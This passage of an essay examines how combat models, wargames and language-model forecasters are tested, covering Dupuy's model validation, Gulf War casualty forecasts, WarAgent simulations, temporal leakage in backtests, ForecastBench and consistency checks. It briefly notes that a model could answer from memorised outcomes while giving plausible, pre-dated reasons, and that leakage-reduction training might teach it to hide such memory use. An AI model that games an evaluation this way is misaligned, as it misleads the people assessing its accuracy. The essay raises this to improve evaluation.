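Much of the later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. The Dupuy Institute's *Do Senior Decisionmakers Understand the Models and Analyses That Guide Their Choices?* (2016) says that a number of Pentagon models still used Lanchester equations. The institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) reports that the Army used the Ardennes data to validate one large model, which it has since stopped using, and never used the Kursk data to validate any. Three Army modellers cited the 1991 report in a 2018 response to the institute but did not say whether the problem still existed, according to the institute's *Engaging the Phalanx (part 7 of 7)* (2019). The problem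 was the subject of the opening briefing at a conference on historical analysis, according to the programme in Lawrence's *Presentations from HAAC* (2022).

Almost all of this comes from one organisation, which sells historical analysis and has its own model to promote. Davis and Blumenthal praised Dupuy's research but thought some of his criticisms of Pentagon models were wrong. The Pentagon now has formal rules for validation, and classified checks may exist. Still, the claim that only one validation, against the Ardennes, has been published would be easy to rebut by listing others, and the Army modellers had an opportunity to do so.

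### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

The tests described so far used battles whose results were already known. Forecasts made before a war avoid that problem, and many were made before the 1991 Gulf War. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) compared them with the official count of 519 American casualties, including 102 killed in action.

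| Forecast | American killed and wounded | Multiple of the actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Up to 30,000 | 58 |
| Third Army, first five days of ground combat | 20,000 | 39 |
| General Schwarzkopf, the commander | 5,000–10,000 | 10–19 |
| Dupuy, in his January 1991 book | 3,337 | 6.4 |
| Dupuy, to Congress in December 1990 | No more than 2,000 | Up to 3.9 |

Schwarzkopf reportedly ran hundreds of simulations between August 1990 and January 1991, using a computer model from an exercise held just before Iraq invaded Kuwait. One run projected 10,000 killed and 35,000 wounded.

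Dupuy was much closer than the Third Army, though still far outside his own factor of 1.5. His book assumed a war of 30 to 42 days, and the ground campaign lasted 100 hours. Anderson notes that adjusting the forecast to five days gives 540, only 4 per cent too high. This is good evidence that Dupuy had roughly the right daily casualty rate, but 540 was not a forecast, because nobody knew in January how long the ground war would last. The Third Army's figure of 20,000 was already for five days, so the same adjustment would not reduce its error.

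The Third Army's figure may have been higher than its best guess. It came from the personnel command, and providing too few hospital beds is a worse mistake than providing too many. Anderson points out that the high figure also had a drawback, because it led the army to give medical support priority over combat power.

Acting on the forecasts may also have helped make them wrong. *The Perfect Enemy*, by the political scientist John Mueller, argues that Iraq's defences, tactics and morale were weak, and that overestimates of its abilities seem to have led to a huge amount of bombing. If the bombing saved American lives on the ground, the forecast of 20,000 was too high partly because commanders took it seriously. No one can say how large this effect was, because no one can observe how the same war would have gone with less bombing.

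### Vietnam, Ukraine and the choice of examples

The best-known success for wargames is probably the SIGMA series, which the American Joint Chiefs of Staff ran on Vietnam in the 1960s. In the 1964 games, bombing North Vietnam did not make it abandon the war in the South, and the United States was drawn in further. The American government began sustained bombing in 1965 anyway, and the result was much the same.

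This is impressive, particularly because it concerned an opponent's will and not just its losses. But SIGMA is famous because its forecast came true. Deciding how much weight to give the next such game would require the results of the Pentagon's other crisis games from those years, including those about crises that fizzled out. The moves of a few players also produced no probability, so it is unclear how confident anyone should have been in the forecast in 1964.

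Lists of famous failures are just as selective. The day after the Gulf War ended, the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991) listed failed predictions, among them heavy casualties, Iraqi chemical attacks and a worldwide wave of terrorism. A newspaper looking for failures would leave out forecasts that were about right. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) gathers forecasts that appeared in the media, which is fairer, though alarming numbers were presumably more likely to be reported.

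The Dupuy Institute made casualty forecasts for the Gulf, Bosnia and Iraq, and counts all three as successes. To consider whether this was luck, it supposes that each forecast had a one-in-three chance of being right. The chance of getting all three right would then be 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. But if 20 organisations had all been guessing at those odds, there would be a 53 per cent chance that at least one got all three right, and people would remember the one that did.

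In 2022, American and British intelligence expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly, as did Putin. They overrated the attacking army, whereas forecasters in 1991 had overrated the defending one. Someone who had learned from the Gulf War that a large, well-equipped attacker wins faster than expected would have made a worse forecast about Ukraine. In both cases, forecasters gave too much credit to the army that looked formidable on paper. This is consistent with Davis and Blumenthal's point about raw force ratios, but two wars, both chosen because the forecasts failed, are not enough to establish a rule.

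A fair test would require choosing the cases before looking at the results. For example, a defence ministry could take every deployment over 30 years, including those in which little happened, find the last official estimate of casualties and duration before each one, and score all the estimates in the same way. It would also have to decide in advance how to treat deliberately cautious estimates.

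### Limits of testing against history

Even a fair list of wars would be short. Suppose always picking the attacker as the winner is right 65 per cent of the time. Showing that a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent does better takes about 72 independent cases, and no country has fought that many major wars in conditions that resemble today's. The institute's 76 battalion battles just exceed that number, but they are not really independent, since all 23 from the First World War were between Americans and Germans in 1918.

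Older wars provide more test cases, but less relevant ones. Dupuy thought that analysts could adjust for the difference between old and new weapons because human behaviour under fire hardly changes. This is plausible for the effect of fear on riflemen, but less convincing for drones or precise long-range missiles, which change who is under fire and when. The NATO analysts who dismissed 1940 were making an excuse, but even a model that reproduced 1940 perfectly could be wrong about a war with satellites.

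Analysts can also overfit their models to past battles. The Lanchester studies estimated their coefficients from the same days of fighting they used to score the equations, and Lawrence based his corrections on battles the model had predicted badly. In principle, analysts can avoid this by fixing all the parameters and then testing the model on battles they did not use to set those parameters. But there are so few detailed records that analysts are reluctant to leave any unused. For each test, they should at least say which inputs a staff could have known the day before the battle.

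Finally, opponents also study past wars. A general who has studied the 1991 Gulf War has good reason not to leave an army in the open desert under American aircraft. The better a model captures how that war was won, the more carefully a sensible opponent will avoid fighting another like it. Studying past wars affects commanders' choices more than casualty rates. A commander may decide not to send a brigade over a bridge because of what he has read, but a brigade caught on one will still suffer much the same losses.

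### The wargamers' reply

Many people who design and run wargames think they shouldn't be scored as predictions, because their games are meant to train staffs or explore decisions. In a comment on an article by Lawrence, a reader who had evaluated Army units wrote that who wins a training exercise hardly matters, provided the staff discovers its mistakes. Some units that did very well in the Gulf did poorly at the Army's main training centre a year later. The reader quoted a late-1990s Army handbook that warned officers not to use training simulations to validate war plans, because the programs did not represent leadership, morale and weather in enough detail. He also compared predicting war with forecasting hurricanes, which is hard even though no opponent is trying to defeat the forecast.

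This is a good defence of a game in which players learn to write orders or notice an option they had overlooked. Lawrence objects that a bad model can teach bad lessons. In an example from Davis and Blumenthal, officers in many large wargames "learned" that an offensive fails without a big numerical advantage, because the models understated the effects of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. The officers came away with this prediction even though nobody had scored the games as predictions.

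Some wargamers claim that their games are useful for more than training. Lawrence quotes one of the people behind C-WAM, an Army board game, as saying that its tactical results are wrong but good enough to tell a good operational idea from a bad one. That can be true if the errors affect every plan equally. Suppose a surprise attack would cause 300 casualties and a slow advance 400. A game that doubles both figures still ranks the surprise attack first. But a game that ignores the advantage of surprise might show 900 casualties for the surprise attack and 800 for the advance, and the staff would choose the worse plan. A game's ranking of plans is also a prediction, so it needs to be checked.

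Compton describes a partial answer from Pentagon studies that combined many games with other methods, in which analysts ran separate models to test the games' assumptions. He says the results of looser wargames often fail such checks. The checks are useful for catching a plan that needs more fuel than the trucks can carry, but they help much less with casualties, because the checking models may rest on the same equations that failed at Kursk.

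## Language models tested on past crises and on live questions

Suppose a staff tests a language model on the Cuban Missile Crisis by describing the situation on 22 October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba and an American blockade about to begin, and asking how likely the crisis is to end in war. The model gives a probability of 2 per cent. No war followed, so the squared error is 0.0004, close to a perfect score of zero. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. A forecast of 40 per cent, within that range, would have an error of 0.16, 400 times as large.

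This result is almost no evidence of the model's ability to forecast, because its training data included many accounts of how the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Kennedy's estimate may even have been better, since a 40 per cent risk of war is compatible with peace. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because it has also learned from historians which details mattered, such as the American missiles in Turkey that became part of a secret bargain. When testers gave Dupuy's combat model information from the result of a battle, they could at least identify which input it was, but nobody can list everything that a language model has learned from hindsight.

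### Replaying the world wars

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had language models play the countries of 1914, of 1939 and of China's Warring States period. They changed the countries' names and slightly altered some of the facts, in an early attempt to stop the models from simply recalling events. A written profile gave each country's leadership, forces, resources, history, main policy and public mood. The 1914 simulation began with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and in each round a country could wait, mobilise, declare war, send messages, or make and break treaties.

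They ran each scenario seven times and compared the sixth round with Wikipedia's account of who had allied, declared war and mobilised. A score of 100 means a perfect match. For the First World War, the averages were:

| Model | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78 | 55 | 92 |
| Claude 2 | 61 | 17 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 8 | 78 |

The high mobilisation scores are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Each score is the number of countries that mobilised in both the simulation and history, divided by the number that mobilised in either, as a percentage. Seven of the eight countries mobilised in 1914, so a program that had every country mobilise, whatever happened, would score 88.

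The answer key for declarations of war also has a gap. It leaves out Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August 1914, although the period that the researchers scored includes that day. A run that matched the key and also got Britain right would score only 83. (GPT-4 had Britain declare war on Germany in one run out of seven.)

When the real names were restored and the models were told to follow history, all three scored 97 on alliances and 100 on mobilisation by the second round, and their runs were nearly identical. They scored only 13 to 19 on declarations of war because they included wars that broke out later. The disguise therefore seems to have suppressed a good deal of recall, though the change of instructions must account for some of the difference.

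How much recall remained is harder to judge. The profile of Britain describes an island whose navy outweighs the next two combined, which is a strong hint even with the name changed. Hua and colleagues tested for memory by training GPT-3.5 further on 108 examples of a false history in which the war never happened. The disguised simulation still ended in a world war every time, which they took as a sign that it did not depend on memory. But GPT-3.5's wars made the least sense to begin with. In one run, France fought the United States. The test would have been more informative on GPT-4, which did best and presumably remembers more.

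The profiles also introduce hindsight. People who knew what happened in 1914 wrote that Germany wanted to expand and that France wanted revenge, so the profiles would have helped even a model trained on no text about the war.

In three runs without an assassination, every country mobilised but none went to war. Hua and colleagues concluded that a war like this was bound to come eventually, but these runs give that conclusion little support. When they cut Germany's army to a third and tripled France's, neither country became more or less ready to fight. This should worry a staff, since a real government would take the loss of two thirds of its army into account. Three scenarios, however well they match, are also fewer than the five battles over which Dupuy wanted a combat model's errors averaged.

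Another approach compares how often models choose each kind of action with how often governments have done so. The International Crisis Behavior dataset, which covers crises since 1918, makes this possible. Researchers who had models play out the dispute over Greenland mapped the models' actions onto its categories. This comparison can show that a model escalates too often overall, but not that it escalates in the right crises. If governments used force in 20 per cent of crises, a model that used force in a random 20 per cent would match that rate but do no better than chance at predicting which crises involved force.

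### How the outcome leaks in

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that temporal leakage is hard to prevent even when testers try. Asking only about events after a model's stated training cut-off isn't enough, because developers publish that date to tell users when answers become unreliable and don't guarantee that the training text contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 replied that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt said that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Only the model's release date sets a strict limit on how recent its training text can be.

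Search engines are another source of leakage. Many forecasting systems look up news, and a tester can restrict the search to pages from before a given date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The pages may be old, but the search engine ranks them using what people later found important. A search for a Ukrainian airfield, limited to 2021, could bring up pages that rank highly only because Russian troops landed there the next year. Dates can also be wrong. One page supposedly from January 2024 highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize that was not announced until that October.

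The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester who reuses the question in 2025 must already know the answer, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer has to be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set revealed their answers this way, and at least 10 per cent in another.

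Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse because their wording can give away the answer. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask without having read that it was. Simple classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80 per cent of that set correctly. Testers who draw on military history can make the same mistake by picking a border because a war broke out there. It would be safer to ask the same question about every tense border in every month, whether or not anything happened.

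### Removing the leaks

Researchers published several remedies in 2026. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduced TimeSPEC, which splits a model's written reasons into single claims and checks when each became public. It removes claims that are too recent, has the model search again, and bases the final forecast only on claims that passed the date check.

To measure leakage, they re-ran the model with different subsets of its claims and recorded how far each claim moved the forecast. The leakage rate is the share of that movement that comes from claims postdating the question. If a forecast moved ten points in total and a leaked claim caused three of them, the rate would be 30 per cent. On 1,942 questions about events before the models' cut-offs, the rates were:

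| Set-up | Qwen3.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the date | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Model given date-limited search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Search made the forecasts more accurate but also increased leakage. On another 827 questions, about events after every model's cut-off, date-limited search produced leakage of 16.7 to 18.5 per cent. The models could not have remembered those outcomes, so the later information must have come through the search engine despite the date limit. TimeSPEC cut the leakage from search by 83 to 89 per cent on the older questions with little loss of accuracy. Qwen's average squared error rose from 0.146 to 0.161, still well below the 0.195 it had without search.

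This approach is weak because it can check only what the model writes down. A model that has memorized how a crisis ended could take its answer from memory and still pass the check by giving plausible reasons that date from before the crisis.

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) instead tried to train the model not to use evidence from after a question's date. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, each with a dated list of evidence. If any answer in the group uses later evidence, the program rewards the group only for avoiding it. The program rewards accuracy once none of the answers use later evidence. On share prices, athletes' salaries and court cases, this reduced leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent. Performance rose by 6 to 13 per cent on tasks where the earlier evidence was informative, and held steady elsewhere.

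Those gains are hard to interpret because the training rewards correct answers about events that the model may remember. It could therefore also teach the model to use its memory without listing it as evidence, in which case a leakage rate near zero would partly reflect unlisted use of memory. No published study has tested either remedy on wars, many of which have famous outcomes.

### Adjusting the score

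A tester can also leave the leakage in and estimate how much it raised the model's score. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off, and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable. They ran it on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, which they split into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models failed the check, although none could have memorised the answers.

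Even without leakage, a model would forecast events soon after its cut-off better than later ones, because it knows more about the world close to that date. A staff officer who stopped reading newspapers in June would also forecast July better than December. Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions the tester asks.

They also calculated how much a partial memory of the outcome reduces a model's error. Suppose a model with no such memory would put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, and the attack happened. Its squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error, so even w = 0.3 removes 51 per cent.

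Under this model of leakage, the distortion is largest for events that surprised people at the time and that the training text covers heavily. Surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor and October 1973 meet both conditions, so backtests on them are among the worst ways to measure forecasting skill.

To separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, the tester needs evidence from outside the backtest. The tester can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cut-off, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops there. The tester can also compare the model with an older one whose training ended before all of the questions, so that it cannot have seen the answers. Suppose the tested model's average error rises from 0.10 before its cut-off to 0.16 after it, while the older model's error on the same questions rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The rises are 0.06 and 0.04,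 and the difference of 0.02 is the estimate of leakage. Adding this to 0.10 gives the tested model an adjusted error of 0.12 on the earlier questions.

Zhang and Stadie's methods found the leakage they had planted in specially trained models. Among leading models, they detected clear leakage in one, at one cut-off. Five others would have looked suspicious under the simple check, but they found no significant leakage in these at the cut-offs they tested. However, the adjustment depends on the older model losing accuracy over time at the same rate as the tested one. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overstates the leakage.

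### Models that stop at a date

The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text from before the event. If a model's training data included nothing written after September 1962, it could not contain the outcome of the missile crisis, so the model's answer would be a forecast rather than recall.

Training a model only on text from before a crisis is expensive, because each test date needs its own model, or at least its own saved version of one. It also limits how good a model for an older crisis can be, since far less digitised text survives from before 1962 than from the years since. Developers normally train a model further on modern conversations and ratings, which could reintroduce hindsight. Misdated documents and later editions of old books could do the same.

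The more basic difficulty is that the staff will not use this model. As Zhang and Stadie point out, a model whose training ended before all the test questions is too outdated to stand in for the one under audit. If the 1962 model forecast the missile crisis well, that would be good evidence that training on text can produce some skill at forecasting crises, but weak evidence about a far larger model trained sixty years later.

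### Live forecasting tests

Testers can avoid leakage entirely by asking about events that have not happened yet and waiting for the outcomes. This is slow but gives much better evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters, examined a system called AIA Forecaster. The claim for this system rested on a backtest in which its average squared error was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the humans. Information from after the forecast date had reached 1.65 per cent of its search results, a small leak that could still matter because the lead was also small. The system's live test covered only 64 prediction markets, too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

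ForecastBench, the best-known live test, is run by the Forecasting Research Institute and compares models with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 in average squared error (the Brier score), and projected that models would draw level in November 2026. They seem to have done so sooner. By July, the results fitted equality better than a lead for either side, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of equal accuracy between the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think the two differed.

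The comparison with humans is indirect because the superforecasters in the original sample and the latest models answered entirely different questions. The institute corrects for how hard each set was. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and programs on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points, so a staff buying a system has to know in advance which bots will do well. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the open Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville,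 who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best people.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions about public events. This result is not due to leakage.

### Markets and conflict questions

It may be partly due to copying. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the test shows forecasters the current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the number is not in dispute. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly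 beaten it. The superforecasters did not clearly beat it either.

For many civilian uses, it hardly matters if a model repeats the market price, since a good price is a sensible forecast. But a military staff planning a river crossing has no market to consult, so a model's score when it can see a price is weak evidence of how well it would forecast for them.

ForecastBench includes questions about armed conflict. Epoch AI explains that the questions not taken from prediction markets are generated automatically from databases, including economic series, share prices and ACLED, a record of political violence worldwide. An ACLED question can ask, for example, whether a country will see more battles over the next month than its recent average. The headline scores combine these questions with others about interest rates and shares, so they don't show how well models forecast conflict. Good Judgment's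 *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that AI has its largest advantage on questions from long data series. On prediction-market questions in April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI, scoring 80.3 points to its 75.8.

Even a separate conflict score would need careful interpretation. The number of battles in a country usually changes slowly, so a forecaster who repeats last month's figure will often do well. That number also depends on the decisions of many commanders, none of whom is trying to prove the forecast wrong.

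Questions about a single war raise a statistical problem that Paleka and colleagues describe for elections. If a test has 40 questions that all depend on whether one country invades another, together they provide about as much evidence as one question. Suppose the probability of an invasion is 50 per cent. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent every time has a squared error of 0.25 on each question. An overconfident forecaster who answers 95 per cent every time has an error of 0.0025 on each if the invasion happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. The overconfident forecaster's average error across the two outcomes is 0.45, much worse than 0.25, but half the time that forecaster will have the lower error on all 40 questions.

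### Consistency checks

In a consistency check, a staff asks a model several related questions and looks for answers that can't all be right. The check doesn't depend on the outcome, so the staff can run it the same day, and leakage is not a concern.

If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that the main attack will come in the north and, asked separately, a 45 per cent chance that it will come in the south, at least one answer is wrong. A gambler who trusted both answers would pay 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the attack comes in the north, and 45 pence for a similar one for the south. At most one ticket can pay out, so the gambler is certain to lose at least 15 pence. The size of this loss is a convenient measure of how inconsistent the forecasts are. Similar checks test whether the model rates an attack within a month as no more likely than one within three months, and whether it gives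 the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

A model that often fails these consistency checks is a poor source of probabilities, whatever its record. Passing them proves much less, because a model could be consistent and still be completely wrong about the enemy. Even a model that always answered "50 per cent" for both bridges would pass.

When an opponent reacts to what it sees, a staff could check the forecast against its own plan. Suppose the model gives a 70 per cent chance of an attack in the north. When asked further, it gives 20 per cent if enemy scouts see the brigade in the north and 90 per cent if they see it in the south. The three answers are consistent only if the brigade has a 29 per cent chance of being in the north (0.29 × 20 + 0.71 × 90 is about 70). If the staff is about to send the brigade north because of the 70 per cent forecast, it needs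 the 20 per cent figure instead, because the 70 per cent depends on the brigade probably being in the south.

This takes a few minutes and would catch the simplest self-negating forecasts, but it relies on the model answering the "if" questions well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the main open problems. AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that success carries over to other kinds of questions.

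### When nobody is trying to defeat the forecast

In both live tests and backtests, the people who decide the outcome usually don't know the forecast, don't care about it, or can't act on it. A central bank, for example, does not set interest rates in response to a model's forecast on ForecastBench. This limitation is separate from leakage, because the backtest at the two bridges misled the staff even though nothing had leaked. A live test would have the same limitation if the future attackers were also unaware of the forecast.

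*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), identifies feedback between forecasts in use and the events they predict as a problem that still needs methods. If a model equals the superforecasters on a thousand live questions, its score is good evidence that it weighs public information sensibly, which is useful against any opponent. But the score doesn't establish that the model's forecasts will be accurate against an opponent who adapts to them.

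An average score can also hide poor results on the questions that matter most to a staff. Suppose a test has 900 questions on which no adversary could try to defeat the forecast, with an average squared error of 0.10, and 100 on which an adversary did try, with an average of 0.30. The overall average is 0.12, which looks very good. But on those 100 questions the model did worse than if it had always answered "50 per cent", which would have scored 0.25.

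### Sorting questions by who could respond

Test organisers could fix part of this with almost no effort by labelling each question before it closes. The two most useful labels would show whether someone who controls the outcome could still change course in time, and whether that person would gain by doing what others don't expect.

| Question | Could the actor change course in time? | Would it gain from surprise? |
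|---|---|---|
| Will the river be more than two metres deep on Friday? | There is no actor | No |
| Will a country have more battles next month than its recent average? | No single actor controls it | Hardly |
| Will an army that needs three weeks to move its bridging equipment cross in the north within three days? | No | Yes |
| Will a government that expects to win easily invade this winter? | Yes | A little |
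| Which of two bridges will the enemy attack next month? | Yes | A great deal |

Only the fifth kind of question is fully exposed to an adapting opponent. A good record on the first four would still be useful, because staffs ask many questions like them, but it would be a mistake to assume that the record would hold for the fifth.

A third label should record what the actor could find out: whether the forecast was public, whether anyone visibly acted on it, and whether the actor could have asked a similar model the same question.

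At least two people should do the labelling, without seeing the forecasts and before the outcome is known, and the organisers should publish how often they agreed. Otherwise hindsight will bias the labels, because after a surprising move it is tempting to decide that the actor had plainly stood to gain from it. The second label will cause the most argument. In late 2021, for example, many sensible people thought that invading Ukraine would leave Russia much worse off, and Putin evidently disagreed.

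Sorting the questions would probably show that few are exposed. If 5 per cent of a 1,000-question test were exposed, that would be 50 questions, well short of the 170 needed to tell a 60 per cent forecast from a 70 per cent one. Organisers would have to deliberately write more exposed questions, on subjects such as auction bids, the timing of surprise elections and where an army will attack next.

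Even a high score on the exposed questions would not show how well the model predicts actors who know its forecast, since they would seldom have seen it. To test this, an organiser could reveal a random half of the forecasts to the people concerned and keep the rest sealed. Nobody should try this with a real attack, but it could be done harmlessly with penalty kicks in football. The model would forecast which way the kicker will shoot, and the organiser would show the kicker half of the forecasts beforehand while the goalkeeper acts on all of them. If the model were right 60 per cent of the time when the forecast was sealed and 45 per cent when it was not, about 173 kicks of each kind would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The result would not carry over directly to generals, who have more than two or three options and much longer to think, but it would measure how much accuracy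 a forecaster with a good record loses when the other side knows its forecast.
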